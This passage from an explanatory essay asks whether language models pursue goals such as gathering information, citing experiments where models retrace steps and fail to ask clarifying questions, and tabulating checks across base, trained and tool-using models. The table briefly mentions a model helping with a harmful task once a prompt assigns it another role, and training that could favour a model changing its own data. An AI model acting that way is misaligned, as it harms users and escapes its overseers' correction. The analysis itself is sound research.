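So far, the evidence for this is weak. In Everitt and colleagues' experiments, the models fell short most clearly when they had to gather information. The paper also cites earlier findings that language models fail to ask clarifying questions. Arghal and colleagues planned to test their model on grids where fog hid most of the squares until the agent came near. They gave up because the model kept retracing its steps and walking towards dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, made the same mistakes.

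These failures may reflect a lack of skill. Arghal and colleagues suggest that companies haven't trained their models on problems like this one, and the models' written reasoning was almost entirely about the next step. But an agent that sought information would at least prefer a hidden corridor to one it had already explored. Until a model does that without instructions, it is better to say that it gathers information when its task calls for it, and that it often gathers too little.

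### The checks at each stage

The table applies the checks to a typical system at each stage. Individual models may differ, especially if a company trains its model on the results of long tasks.

| Check | Base model | After further training | In a loop with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| What might have the goal? | The characters in the text | The assistant that training favours | The whole system, including its stored instructions |
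| Does "to learn" name an objective? | Only as shorthand for lowering the prediction loss | No, since training favours highly rated answers | Only if the instructions ask for information |
| Which claim could be false? | "David wants the job" | "It avoids harmful tasks" | "It is trying to build the tallest tower" |
| What would count against it? | David's reference stays lukewarm when he no longer needs the job | It helps with a harmful task as soon as the prompt gives it another role | It stops measuring while it still can't tell which blocks are tallest |
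| Does the goal help to predict behaviour? | Yes for a character, hardly at all for the model | Yes for the kinds of task it avoids, doubtful for distant outcomes | Yes for the goal in the prompt, with lapses |
| Could training favour changing its own data? | Not in ordinary training | Yes, if it scores whole conversations | Yes, if it scores the results of actions |
| Does it act in order to learn? | No | Seldom, since models often fail to ask clarifying questions | Sometimes, as a means to its task |
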